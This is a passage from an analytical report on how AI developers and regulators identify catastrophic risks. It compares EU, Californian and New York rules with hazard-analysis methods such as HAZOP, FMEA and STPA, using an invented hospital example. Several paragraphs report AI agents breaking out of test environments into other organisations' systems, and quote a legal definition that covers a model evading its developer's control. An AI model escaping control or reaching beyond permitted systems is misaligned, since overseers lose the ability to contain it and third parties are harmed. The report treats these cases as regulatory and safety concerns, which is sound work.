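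Signatories must describe their identification process in a report to the AI Office on each model, and keep track of "key decisions" in case the Office asks for them. An official could ask why a company rejected the market panic, but members of the public mostly can't. CSET regrets that companies must publish summaries of these reports only in limited circumstances, and then only as far as necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk.

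A signatory must complete the whole process, including the search for risks, before it puts a model on the market, and must repeat it if it has reason to think its case for the model's safety no longer holds. A serious incident or near miss can be such a reason, even if it involved a similar model from another company. For its most capable models, the signatory must also update the report at least every six months, with some exceptions. It may reuse parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate, so a weak first search could carry over into later ones.

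The model-sharing company Hugging Face warned in *EU AI Act*, its comments on the Code's first draft, that work on the listed risks would take resources away from risks better supported by recent evidence. The final Code partly addresses this by requiring companies to search for other risks. But companies must still fully analyse the four specified risks every time, while they must do the same for any other risk only if they decide that it qualifies.

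### Who signed, and what the Commission has enforced

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta announced in 2025 that it would not sign and is not on the list, but the AI Act still binds it. The list doesn't show which of the 21 have models that fall under the safety chapter. While drafting the code, the chairs assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have such models.

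The named risks have a visible effect on those companies. Anthropic's own scaling policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, but the Code requires it to have a measurable tier for cyber offence. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its *Preparedness Framework*, but it covers harmful manipulation in the governance framework it wrote partly for the EU. There is far less public evidence of how signatories search for other risks, largely because they can keep their reports confidential.

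Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has had the power to request documents, evaluate models itself, demand corrective steps and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The article quotes the Commission's description of what providers must address, which includes threats to fundamental rights alongside the four specified risks. A company that treats those four as the complete list would risk the Commission reading the Act more broadly.

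The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to the lawyer Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55, which include assessing and mitigating such risks. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* lists the subjects as safety, security, external evaluation and monitoring after release. A company that ignores a request or gives a misleading answer risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that a Commission spokesman said in September the Commission could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases.

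In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information after their AI agents had broken out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, relays a report that the questions included how the companies had changed their risk assessments in response. This comes closest to an official check on whether a company reassessed its risks after an unexpected incident. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, admitted that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and that companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. She called information requests the first step and said that investigations could follow, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

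Companies may dispute whether the Act applies to such cases. Some lawyers argue that it covers only models already on the market, whereas these incidents happened during tests. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission would not apply the rules to testing itself, but that they do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. If a court rejects that reading, the Commission will have less power over dangers that arise before release.

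### California, New York and the general standards

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, counts a risk as catastrophic only if "a single incident" could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute by giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

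Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess whether their models have capabilities that could pose such a risk. The law requires them to look for dangers within the listed routes, but not to search for other routes. A market panic caused by AI agents could destroy far more than $1 billion and still fall outside the law, unless the agents had also escaped control or done something like theft.

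New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version legislators passed in 2025 covered "critical harm" through CBRN weapons or through a model committing a crime "with no meaningful human intervention". Later amendments brought it closer to California's law. One advantage of a closed definition in such laws is that companies facing penalties can reasonably expect to know in advance what the law covers.

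The general standards contain no list of catastrophes. ISO 31000, the general risk management guideline, advises organisations to identify risks whether or not they control the sources, and to consider signs of emerging risks as well as the limits and biases of their own knowledge. ISO/IEC 23894 applies the same process to AI and adds common sources of risk, such as the level of automation. The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards institute, calls for staff and methods to regularly identify and track existing, unanticipated and emergent risks.

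All three are voluntary guidance. Ziosi and colleagues note that the standards bodies wrote most AI risk standards for narrow systems, before general-purpose models became prominent. Under NIST's framework, for example, an organisation should state why it is building a system and in what settings people will use it, which the developer of a general-purpose model can do only in part. SB 53 gives these standards some influence, since a developer must explain in its published framework how it incorporates national and international standards. A Californian developer could therefore choose to commit itself to a broader search than the statute requires.

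## Hazard analysis by prompts and deviations

The EU's Code of Practice lets each signatory choose how to look for unlisted risks. Engineers in other industries faced the same task decades ago, and many of them reviewed the drawings and relied on experience. *Identification of Hazards*, from IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, calls this the "eyeball" approach and rejects it. Companies used it for many years, but it didn't work because it had no structure and depended on what the team happened to know.

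The methods that replaced it provide structure through standard prompts, which a team applies to every part of a design. *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) puts the number of safety analysis techniques in industrial use at over 100, though analysts regularly apply only a few. The international standard IEC 31010 exists largely to help people choose among such techniques. The best-known prompt-based methods differ mainly in what the prompts are about and how much of the design must exist before a team can apply them.

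### Preliminary hazard analysis and HAZID

Preliminary hazard analysis grew out of the US military's system safety programmes in the 1960s. Teams do it early, often before there is a detailed design. In New South Wales, a company that wants to build a hazardous plant submits this analysis with its planning application, to show that the risk isn't high enough to rule out approval. The NSW Department of Planning's *HAZOP Guidelines* (2011) lists the later steps, which are a HAZOP and an updated hazard analysis during design, a safety study for construction, and regular independent audits once the plant is running.

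Offshore oil and gas companies call a similar exercise a HAZID, short for hazard identification study. Australian regulations require the operator of an offshore facility to identify "all hazards having the potential to cause a major accident event", meaning an event that could kill several people at or near the facility. This rule sets a minimum severity but does not limit the kinds of hazard, whereas California's SB 53 restricts both. NOPSEMA's *Hazard identification* (2025), guidance from Australia's offshore safety regulator, explains how operators can comply.

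The team starts with whatever information exists at that stage, such as a description of the facility, a list of its hazardous materials, the purpose of each part, and records of accidents at similar sites. Team members often look first for energy sources, such as pressure, heavy loads, electricity and flammable gas, because something has to supply the force or heat that injures people. They go through the facility area by area. NOPSEMA suggests questions for each area, such as what people do there only occasionally, whether trouble could spread from a neighbouring area, and whether a safety measure could create a new hazard.

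NOPSEMA recommends including designers, suppliers and people who will work on the facility on the team, and judging their contributions by knowledge, not seniority. The team produces a table that links each hazard to its causes, the events it could lead to and the existing controls. The record should also include assumptions and points of disagreement.

NOPSEMA values accident records but advises operators not to rely on them alone, because a recorded incident is "just one example out of a vast range of potential incidents". It is stricter about checklists, advising teams to use them only as a final check that other studies have missed nothing, since a checklist may not cover hazards specific to one facility and doesn't encourage lateral thinking. An AI developer's fixed risk list is a short checklist. NOPSEMA was writing about oil platforms, but its reasons would apply at least as well to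 AI, which is newer and has a shorter accident record.

A team can't find hazards in details that nobody has designed yet, such as a valve on the wrong side of a pump. Early entries also tend to be vague. NOPSEMA's example is "corrosion", which is of little use until someone records where it could occur, under what conditions and how fast. The entry "cyberattack" on a developer's list has the same problem.

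### A hospital example

The following example is invented. A hospital uses an AI model to write medication instructions for patients who are going home. The records system sends the model a patient's prescription. The model drafts a one-page sheet in plain English that explains which drugs to take, how much and when. A nurse checks the draft on screen and approves it, and the system then sends the sheet to the patient's phone.

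Before launch, the hospital brings together a nurse, a doctor, a ward pharmacist, an engineer from the software supplier, a former patient and an outside chair. In a chemical plant they would begin with energy sources, but here the main source of danger is the drugs. Their preliminary hazard list might look like this:

- Some drugs have a narrow safety margin. Too much of a blood thinner can cause a serious bleed, and too little can allow a stroke.
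- The model may state the wrong dose, or invent a drug.
- A tired nurse may approve a sheet that contains a mistake.
- Patients have died after taking methotrexate every day. People with arthritis normally take it once a week.
- A stranger may see private medical information.

This list is reasonable for an hour's work, and it covers what most people would worry about if they heard a hospital was using AI this way. But apart from privacy, every entry is about either a sheet with the wrong words on it or a drug that would make such a mistake dangerous.

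### HAZOP

In 1963, three people at Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), then a major British chemical company, spent three days a week for four months studying the design of a new phenol plant. They began by looking for alternatives to each part of the design, then asked instead how each part might deviate from what its designers intended. This approach became the hazard and operability study, which is now a standard method in the chemical and process industries.

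A HAZOP requires a nearly finished design. For a chemical plant, this means accurate piping and instrumentation diagrams, which show every pipe, valve and sensor. The NSW guide recommends a team of about five to eight people. A typical team has an independent chair, the engineers responsible for the process, the equipment, the electrics and the instruments, and the manager who will run the plant. At least one of them needs the authority to approve expensive changes. The work proceeds as follows:

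1. The chair picks one section of the design, called a node, and the designer explains its intention. A node might be a single pipe that should carry a certain liquid at a certain rate.
2. The team combines a guideword with a parameter, such as flow, pressure or temperature. "More" and "flow" give the deviation "more flow".
3. The team discusses what could cause the deviation and what would follow from it.
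4. If the cause is credible and the consequence serious, they consider whether existing safeguards are good enough.
5. If not, they record an action and the name of the person responsible, then move to the next guideword.

The seven standard guidewords are "no", "more", "less", "as well as" (something extra happens), "part of" (only some of the intention happens), "reverse" and "other than" (something else entirely happens). Once the team has covered every pipe, it reviews the plant as a whole with broader prompts such as "start up", "shutdown" and "fire and explosion". The meetings are for finding problems, and the team normally leaves difficult solutions for later. A medium-sized plant with about 1,200 pieces of equipment and piping takes around 40 meetings, and the NSW guide recommends keeping sessions to half a day because the process becomes tedious.

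The guide includes a fictional study of a refinery that recovers kerosene from waste solvent. The team notices that the distillation column could suck in air as it cools after a shutdown, and that the air could form an explosive mixture with kerosene vapour at the next start-up. No equipment has to break for this to happen. The remedy is a continuous supply of nitrogen. The team also recommends a tank to give the hot heating oil room to expand, then realises that this safeguard would introduce a new hazard, because moisture could enter through the tank's vent and cause a steam explosion when the oil is reheated.

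The NSW Department of Planning overstates the case when it says that guidewords ensure a team explores "every conceivable way" in which operation could deviate from the design. NOPSEMA considers HAZOP less suitable for mechanical failures and for outside events such as a ship hitting the platform. It also warns that a team working section by section may miss hazards that arise from interactions between sections.

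Crowley and Bowker complain in *HAZOPS are not the only fruit* that the word "HAZOP" now means many different things to different people, so an outsider who hears that a company has done one should also ask what the company did.

### How a guideword finds a hazard

For the invented hospital, the chair chooses the delivery of instructions to the patient as one node. The team agrees on this intention: "Before going home, the patient receives a sheet that states the drugs, doses and times in their current prescription."

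This gives four obvious parameters: drug, dose, time and recipient. Seven guidewords and four parameters make 28 combinations, although some are meaningless, such as "reverse recipient". The team drops those and adds "late", a common extra guideword where timing matters. It also writes out "wrong recipient", which is a version of "other than". Six of the resulting rows might be:

| Guideword | Deviation | Possible cause | Consequence | Existing safeguard | Action |
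|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (dose) | The sheet doesn't mention a drug the patient has at home | The doctor stopped the drug, so it isn't on the prescription | The patient assumes nothing has changed and keeps taking it | None | List stopped drugs under a separate heading |
| More | The sheet turns a weekly dose into a daily one | The model follows the pattern of most other drugs | Overdose, possibly fatal | Nurse's check | Block daily instructions for weekly drugs |
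| Less | The patient takes half the intended dose | The sheet says "one tablet", but the pharmacy supplies half-strength tablets | The treatment fails | Pharmacy label | State the dose in milligrams and in the tablets supplied |
| Other than | The sheet names a different drug | Two drugs have similar names, such as hydralazine and hydroxyzine | The patient is confused, or asks a pharmacist for the wrong drug | Nurse's check | Compare names with the prescription automatically |
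| Late | The nurse approves the sheet after the prescription has changed | The doctor changes the dose after the model has written the draft | The patient follows an out-of-date dose | None | Cancel the draft whenever the prescription changes |
| Wrong recipient | Another person receives the sheet | The phone number is out of date | A stranger sees private information, and the patient has no instructions | None | Confirm the number before the patient leaves |

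The "late" row is the clearest case of a hazard that nobody had named. When the chair reads out the word, the team has to work out what could be late. The nurse mentions that on busy days she approves the morning's drafts together in the afternoon. The doctor then remembers that she often changes doses around midday, when blood results come back. Until then, neither had any reason to think these habits were dangerous.

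In this scenario the model copies the prescription accurately, and the nurse carefully compares the draft with the morning's version of the prescription, which is displayed beside it. The sheet would pass a test of the model's accuracy, and retraining the model wouldn't help. The preliminary list led the team to look for mistakes in the text, while the word "late" made them think about when each step happens. Having the nurse and the doctor in the same room also helped. NOPSEMA recommends mixed teams because people from different work groups can together identify hazards that no group would see alone.

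An invented example can show how a guideword leads a team to an unnamed hazard, but experiments are needed to find out how often this happens in real studies.

### The structured what-if technique

Forty meetings are hard to justify for a small system or one whose design may soon change. The structured what-if technique (SWIFT) began as a quicker alternative to HAZOP in the process industries, and hospitals now use it too. A SWIFT team examines a whole system or a large part of it, so the team can work from an outline description instead of detailed drawings.

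*Structured What-If Technique as a Risk Assessment Tool* describes a workshop in which a facilitator first explains the scope and purpose, then takes the group through preset headings such as "timing" and "amount". Participants supply the questions, which often start with "what if" or "how could". The participants should be much the same as for a HAZOP, but the facilitator has more influence over the result because the group has no diagram to ensure that it considers every part. According to the UK Ministry of Defence, the group finishes each category with a checklist and records its answers in four columns: "What If", "Consequences", "Existing Safeguards" and "Recommendations".

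Under "timing", somebody at the hospital might ask what happens if the patient receives two sheets. This could happen if the doctor changed a dose just after the nurse approved the first sheet. The patient might follow the old sheet or take both doses. The date on each sheet is a weak safeguard, so the group might recommend that every new sheet state clearly that it replaces the previous one.

Alan Card, who co-wrote *Beyond FMEA* (2012) with Ward and Clarkson, recommends a further step in *A new way to figure out what went wrong*. The group would then ask what barriers stand in the way of each proposed fix and what bad things it could cause. For instance, the patient's daughter may organise the tablets, and she may have only the first sheet.

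The Ministry of Defence considers SWIFT best suited to relatively simple failures and notes that people most often use it alongside more structured methods. A group that discusses a system at a high level can easily miss a hazard that depends on one setting or one connection. Card, Ward and Clarkson suggest using SWIFT on its own or as a first stage that lets a team save more detailed analysis for the parts that need it.

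### Failure mode and effects analysis

A HAZOP team begins with a deviation and looks for its causes and effects. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the team begins with a component, lists the ways it could fail (its failure modes), and works out what each failure would do to the rest of the system. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner credit NASA with developing the method in 1971, although some histories trace it to the US military in the 1940s. FMEA is common in aerospace and car manufacturing, and hospitals have their own version.

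The team needs a description of the system and its components, and engineers who know how those components behave. It first decides which parts to include and then lists each part's failure modes. Next it works out the effects and possible causes of each failure, and finally it scores them. The usual score is the risk priority number:

risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection

Teams often score each factor from 1 to 10, so the worst possible result is 1,000. A high detection score means that people are unlikely to notice the failure in time.

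One component in the hospital example is the link that carries prescriptions to the model. It could send nothing or an old version. If it sends nothing, the nurse sees a blank draft and writes the instructions herself, so the team might score this 3 × 5 × 1 = 15. An old version is more dangerous and much harder to notice, so it might score 8 × 4 × 9 = 288. The team would record each failure mode in a separate row, with its effect, causes, scores and recommended action.

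With FMEA, the hospital could therefore find one version of the out-of-date dose, in which the link fails to pass on a change. It would be less likely to find the HAZOP team's version, in which the link works and the danger comes from the order in which the doctor and the nurse do their jobs. The NSW Department of Planning notes that FMEA is good at identifying important single failures but ineffective at finding combinations of failures, and that teams don't usually consider human operators specifically. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner say it is also weak at finding flaws in software and interactions between components.

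In hospitals, FMEA has a reputation as the gold standard. Card disputes this, arguing that there is no sign FMEA's extra time leads to better results than SWIFT. But Card, Ward and Clarkson describe the evidence on SWIFT in healthcare as limited, so this does not strongly support either method. A completed table can also look more objective than it is. Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, note that earlier research found the reliability of some of these methods to be low.

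### The need for a design intent

A HAZOP team can identify deviations only if someone has stated what each node should do. Otherwise, guide words such as "more" and "late" have no meaning. NOPSEMA recommends having designers present partly because they can explain what they intended.

Any gap in the stated intention is likely to become a gap in the analysis. The hospital's intention doesn't include whether the patient can understand the sheet. A patient who reads no English would still receive a sheet listing the right drugs, doses and times before going home, so the team would have no deviation to record. The intention also has no requirement that the prescription be correct. If a doctor prescribes ten times the right dose and the model copies it accurately, the system is working as intended. An experienced chair might notice both problems and rewrite the intention, but the guidewords don't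 require it.

FMEA depends on a different kind of prior knowledge, which is how each part can fail and how often. A valve can stick open, stick shut or leak, and maintenance records show roughly how often each happens. The hospital's phone system also has familiar ways of failing, but the AI model doesn't. The team can write "states the wrong dose" in the table, but that describes a bad result, not which part failed or under what conditions. The team also has little basis for an occurrence score, especially if the supplier updates the model every month. Analysts using STPA on the same hospital would instead start from the losses to avoid and the people and software in control, so they wouldn't need a list of known failures.

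Preliminary hazard analysis and SWIFT are less demanding. A team can begin once it knows roughly what the system is for and who will use it, but the results will probably be less specific.

The hospital tool has a clear design intent because the hospital gave the model one job. It is much less obvious that a general-purpose model has one a HAZOP team could use.

### From a long list to a set of priorities

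An open-ended search can produce hundreds of entries, many of them trivial. The NSW Department of Planning's *Hazard Analysis* (2011) places ranking after identification, and NOPSEMA advises operators to keep identification separate from the later stages except at very simple facilities. People are presumably more willing to suggest an odd possibility if they don't have to defend its probability at the same time.

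The results go into a risk register, which safety engineers also call a hazard log. This is a table of every hazard the organisation knows about, what it has decided to do about each one, and who is responsible. With invented scores from 1 to 5, part of the hospital's register might look like this:

| Hazard | Severity | Likelihood | Score | Decision | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse approves an out-of-date dose | 4 | 4 | 16 | Fix before launch | Software supplier |
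| Sheet turns a weekly drug into a daily one | 5 | 2 | 10 | Fix before launch, because it could kill | Chief pharmacist |
| Tablets differ in strength from the sheet | 3 | 4 | 12 | Fix within three months; pharmacist explains the dose until then | Ward pharmacist |
| Phone system fails | 1 | 4 | 4 | Accept; nurse prints the sheet | Ward manager |

The hospital should treat the scores as a rough guide. The weekly drug scores lower than the tablet strength, but the hospital fixes it first because the possible harm is much worse. FMEA's risk priority number can also rank a more severe failure lower. It multiplies three scores, so a potentially fatal failure with scores of 10, 2 and 3 gets 60, while a moderate one with scores of 4, 5 and 4 gets 80.

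The likelihood figures are particularly doubtful. NOPSEMA warns that people often rate an event as very unlikely because they assume existing controls work well, when those controls may be unproven or deteriorate. It therefore advises against dropping a hazard simply because it seems improbable.

The owner of a risk has to decide whether to accept what remains after treatment or spend more to reduce it. In Britain and Australia, the usual standard is "as low as reasonably practicable". Feakins and colleagues explain that an owner may stop when the cost of further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. They think AI developers are already well placed to keep hazard logs because developers publish evaluations and system cards, which are reports on a model's risks and safeguards. That seems somewhat generous, since a system card covers the risks a developer chose to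 assess, while a hazard log would also have to include the hazards the developer identified and set aside.

Offshore operators already make this kind of selection. Under NOPSEMA's guidance, they screen every identified hazard for whether it could cause a major accident. Hazards that could cause one go on to a detailed formal assessment, and the rest stay in the facility's ordinary safety management system. If it is unclear whether a hazard could cause a major accident, the operator should keep it in the formal assessment. An operator that removes a hazard from further consideration should document the decision so that others can follow the reasoning.

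An AI developer could likewise search widely for hazards, build thresholds and evaluations for only a few of the worst risks, and record why it left the others out. The meetings and the register would still take skilled people considerable time.

A register also goes out of date. NOPSEMA expects operators to repeat hazard identification before they modify a facility, after an accident or a near miss, when they discover a weak control, and at set intervals. The set intervals matter because small changes accumulate, often without any hazard study. *Development of a Creeping Change HAZID Methodology* (Goff and Holroyd, 2017) calls this creeping change. At the hospital, the supplier might adjust the model a little each month while the number of sheets per nurse rises from 20 a shift to 60. Nobody would call any one of these changes a modification, but after a year the nurse's check, the main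 safeguard in several rows of the HAZOP table, could be far weaker than the team assumed.

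## Systems-theoretic process analysis

The nurse's check could weaken over a year without any part of the hospital's system breaking. Nancy Leveson, an engineering professor at MIT, developed systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) with accidents that arise this way in mind. Leveson (2011) recalls in *Engineering a Safer World* that by about 2000 she had grown discouraged, because engineers were diligently carrying out safety analyses that didn't seem to have much effect on accidents. She concluded that the analyses relied on an outdated theory of what causes accidents.

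### Accidents in which nothing fails

The older theory treats an accident as a chain of failures. In *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) illustrate it with a tank. Moisture gets in and corrodes the metal, the weakened tank bursts under pressure, and the fragments injure someone. An engineer can prevent the injury by breaking the chain at any point, for instance by using stronger metal or putting a barrier around the tank. An engineer who knows the probability of each event given the one before it can multiply these probabilities to get the probability of the whole chain.

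Analyzing a system's parts separately works if each part behaves the same in the system as it does when tested alone, and if the parts interact in few and known ways. Leveson and Thomas accept that older electromechanical systems met these conditions closely enough. They think software changed this by letting engineers build systems with more interactions than anyone can foresee. Software also doesn't wear out, and Leveson (2026) argues in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* that most losses involving software come from errors in its requirements. In these cases the program does what its developers intended, but what they intended was unsafe in the situation that arose.

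NASA's Mars Polar Lander, for example, was probably lost even though its sensors and software both worked as designed. The software had to shut off the descent engines as soon as very sensitive sensors in the legs detected a landing, but those sensors also gave false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected this, but nobody had written it into the software's requirements, perhaps because the software wasn't supposed to be running at that point. The software engineers had started it early to even out the load on the processor, and it probably registered a false signal as a landing and cut the engines 40 metres above the ground.

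Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, describes this crash as a control problem. A controller, here the computer, issues control actions such as "shut off the engines". It chooses them using a process model, its picture of the current state of what it controls, which it updates from feedback. Misleading feedback from the legs made the computer's process model indicate that the probe was on the ground. Controllers can also be people, whose process models are their beliefs, or organisations such as a regulator.

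Leveson calls this theory System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP). It still counts component failure as a cause of inadequate control, but adds others, such as missing feedback, poor management and conflicting instructions.

Leveson and Thomas place HAZOP among the chain-of-events methods, with deviations in place of failures. This seems a little harsh, since the refinery team in the NSW guide found an explosive mixture that could form without any equipment breaking. A clearer difference is that a HAZOP team looks for departures from the design intention, whereas STPA analysts aren't supposed to assume that the intention is safe. A system can be unsafe even when it works as specified, as the lander's software did.

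### Losses, hazards and constraints

An STPA begins with the system's stakeholders deciding which outcomes they find unacceptable. These outcomes, called losses, can include deaths, pollution, a failed mission or a leak of sensitive information.

The analysts then identify the hazards that could lead to those losses. In STPA, a hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under some worst-case set of outside conditions. This is narrower than the ISO/IEC definition, under which the chlorine in a waterworks tank is itself a hazard. The waterworks needs its chlorine, so in STPA the hazard would be chlorine escaping from the tank. The escape counts as a hazard even though wind might carry the gas away from everyone, because the engineers can control the escape but not the wind. Similarly, aircraft have to fly, so the hazard is two aircraft flying too close together rather than "aircraft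 in flight".

Leveson and Thomas recommend no more than about seven to ten hazards at this stage, all describing the whole system. An entry such as "brake failure" names a cause, and starting from it makes other causes easier to overlook. For the invented hospital, a short list might be:

- **Loss 1:** A patient dies or suffers injury.
- **Loss 2:** A stranger learns private medical information.
- **Hazard 1:** A patient at home has instructions that don't match the treatment they currently need (could lead to loss 1).
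- **Hazard 2:** A patient goes home without instructions they can understand (loss 1).
- **Hazard 3:** Somebody else has the patient's instructions (loss 2).

Analysts restate each hazard as a constraint that rules it out, such as "a patient's instructions must match the treatment they currently need". They can also write constraints for when prevention fails. For example, if a patient has the wrong instructions, the hospital must find out and correct them before the next dose.

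Such constraints are useful because a system can remain in a hazardous state for a long time before anyone suffers a loss. *The Evolution of SRE at Google*, by Tim Falzone and Ben Treynor Sloss (USENIX), describes an outage in 2021. Google has a program that reduces the computing resources reserved for a service when the service isn't using them all. The program received incorrect usage data for a critical service and calculated a quota far below what the service needed. The system delayed the cut for several weeks so that someone could intervene, but it didn't notify anyone. The cut then took effect and caused a significant outage. The usage data was wrong, but the program and the delay both worked as designed.

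### The control structure

In the second step, analysts draw the system as a set of control loops, with commands running downwards and feedback running upwards. Leveson and Thomas call this diagram a control structure. It shows who can instruct whom, without assuming that anyone obeys. The hospital's could contain these loops, given here as a table:

| Controller | Control action | Acts on | Feedback |
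|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital managers | Set the number of nurses per shift | Ward staff | Monthly incident reports |
| Software supplier | Updates the model | The model | Accuracy tests |
| Doctor | Changes a prescription | Records system | Blood results |
| Nurse | Approves the draft | Delivery of the sheet | The draft, beside a saved copy of the prescription |
| Patient | Takes the drugs | Their own treatment | The sheet, and how they feel |

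Two gaps in feedback are visible before any further analysis. The nurse gets no feedback when a doctor changes a prescription, although her decision depends on it. The managers get no feedback on how many sheets each nurse approves, so they could easily miss the rise from 20 a shift to 60.

Gaps in feedback seem to be common in software. In *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google*, Google reports that most developers design the path for commands thoughtfully but spend less time, if any, on the path for feedback. When its trainers introduce STPA to a new team, they often find missing or inadequate feedback in the team's system.

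### Unsafe control actions

The analysts next take each control action and look for circumstances in which it would lead to a hazard. It can do so in four ways: nobody gives it, somebody gives it when it causes a hazard, somebody gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or it stops too soon or lasts too long. For "nurse approves the draft", the results might include:

| Form | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
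|---|---|---|
| Not given | The nurse approves no draft before a patient with new drugs goes home | 2 |
| Given when it causes a hazard | The nurse approves the draft when the prescription has changed since the model wrote it | 1 |
| Given when it causes a hazard | The nurse approves a sheet in English for a patient who can't read English | 2 |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The nurse approves the draft before the doctor has reviewed that day's blood results | 1 |
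| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The approval stays in force after the doctor changes the dose | 1 |

Every entry needs a context, because approving a draft is normally right. Leveson and Thomas want the context to describe the real situation, such as "the prescription has changed", rather than the controller's beliefs about it. The reasons for a mistaken belief belong in the next step.

Leveson and Thomas apply the form in the last row only to actions with a duration, such as braking, but the nurse's approval is a single click. For this row, the approval counts as lasting until somebody withdraws it. The analysts could instead treat it as a click, list "withdraw the approval" as another control action, and consider what happens if nobody takes that action. Either way, they discover that the hospital has no way to withdraw an approved sheet.

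The team again inverts each row to get a constraint. For example, the nurse must not approve a draft if the prescription has changed since the model wrote it.

Leveson and Thomas describe the four forms as "provably complete". That is plausible, since the forms cover whether, when and for how long somebody gives a command. But a team using them could still overlook a context, such as a patient who can't read English. Klein (2025), in slides for software engineers, promises a "comprehensive list of all the ways a system can have a loss", which goes too far for the same reason.

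### A loss scenario without a failure

In the last step, analysts explain how each unsafe control action could happen. A controller may break down, follow a poor procedure, receive an unsafe instruction from another controller, or have a process model that doesn't match reality. When the process model is wrong, analysts must also find out why feedback didn't correct it.

For example, a nurse might approve a draft after the prescription has changed. At 10 a.m. the model drafts a sheet for a patient who takes 5 mg of warfarin, a blood thinner, each day. The draft is accurate. At 12.15 p.m. blood results show that the patient is clotting too slowly, so the doctor reduces the dose to 3 mg, and the records system stores the change correctly. At 2.30 p.m. the nurse compares the draft with the copy of the prescription beside it. Both still say 5 mg, so she approves the sheet. The patient goes home,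 follows it exactly and has a serious bleed.

The nurse believed the dose was current because the screen showed a copy saved at 10 a.m. The designers had sensibly saved that copy so the nurse could see exactly what the model had been given. This helped her catch the model's mistakes, but the screen couldn't show a later change of dose. The doctor had no reason to phone the ward, since she had put the new dose in the official record. The nurse was approving the drafts in one batch because the managers had given her 60.

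The software could therefore cancel the draft, show the current prescription beside the saved copy, or alert the nurse. But none of these remedies helps if the doctor changes the dose at 3 p.m., after the nurse has approved the sheet. In that case, the hospital needs a way to recall the sheet and confirm that the patient has seen the new one.

Analysts also look for scenarios in which a correct command has no effect. The nurse may approve a correct sheet, but the phone system may deliver it two days late. Or the sheet may arrive on time, but the patient may instead trust the label on an old box of tablets at home.

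### What the HAZOP team found

The HAZOP team had already found the late approval, and much more quickly. STPA took more work, but it traced the problem to the saved copy on the nurse's screen and to the managers' staffing decisions. It also showed that nobody can recall an approved sheet.

The STPA table includes the patient who can't read English, but the HAZOP missed this case, mostly because the teams stated their starting points differently. The HAZOP team's design intention was that the patient should receive a sheet with the right contents, while the STPA team's hazard 2 covers instructions the patient can't understand. If the STPA team had defined hazard 1 as a mismatch with the *prescription*, instead of with the treatment the patient needs, they would have missed the doctor who prescribes the wrong dose, as the HAZOP team did.

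The HAZOP table includes hazards that analysis of this one control action didn't produce, such as an out-of-date phone number and the pharmacy supplying half-strength tablets when the sheet says "one tablet". The analysts would probably find the out-of-date number when they examined how the sheet reaches the patient. They might well miss the half-strength tablets, because the control structure doesn't include a pharmacy.

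Leveson and Thomas say that, in every comparison, STPA found everything that HAZOP and other traditional methods found, plus many more scenarios. They developed and teach the method, and they support the claim largely with a collection of workshop presentations, which are weaker evidence than controlled experiments.

### Cost and volume

Leveson and Thomas also claim that STPA costs much less than the traditional methods. In Abdulkhaleq and Wagner's student experiment, however, analysts with little or no experience needed more time for STPA than for FMEA or fault trees, diagrams that trace an accident back to combinations of failures.

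*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025), which mainly tests the method on an AI system, also cites a pilot that Google published in 2021. Two engineers working part-time for five months found defects in a Google service. Google judged that the same analysis, done in advance, "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". If that is right, the pilot took little effort relative to the potential benefit.

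But this is an organisation's account of its own project. The engineers made the judgement in hindsight, when it is easier to see how an analysis would have prevented an outage. There was apparently no comparison group, so the figures don't show what two good engineers would have found in five months by another method.

Falzone and Treynor Sloss describe Google's later work similarly. Each analysis took engineer-weeks, and together they produced hundreds of scenarios. *STPA for Program Management* (2025) describes a much smaller analysis, of a programme that curates training material on generative AI. Two facilitators and the programme's owner each spent about an hour a week on it for four months, or roughly 50 hours in total. The presenters considered the result accurate but "not exhaustive".

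The number of scenarios can be as much of a problem as the time the analysis takes. The hospital's control structure has only five control actions. With four forms for each action, two unsafe control actions per form and five scenarios per unsafe control action, the team would have 5 × 4 × 2 × 5 = 200 scenarios to read. Real numbers will vary, and some forms won't apply, but a system with 50 control actions could produce thousands. Leveson and Thomas suggest starting with a simplified diagram and adding detail later. Because every scenario traces back to a loss, the team can also deal with the worst losses first. The Finnish research centre VTT treats prioritising the results as an extension to the four steps, so users evidently need more than the steps alone provide.

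### Dependence on the diagram

The missing pharmacy shows the method's main technical weakness. Analysts examine the control actions in their diagram, so if they leave out a controller, they will probably miss its unsafe actions too. Leveson and Thomas acknowledge that a control structure also doesn't normally show purely physical relationships, such as how close two tanks are or how a fire might spread between them.

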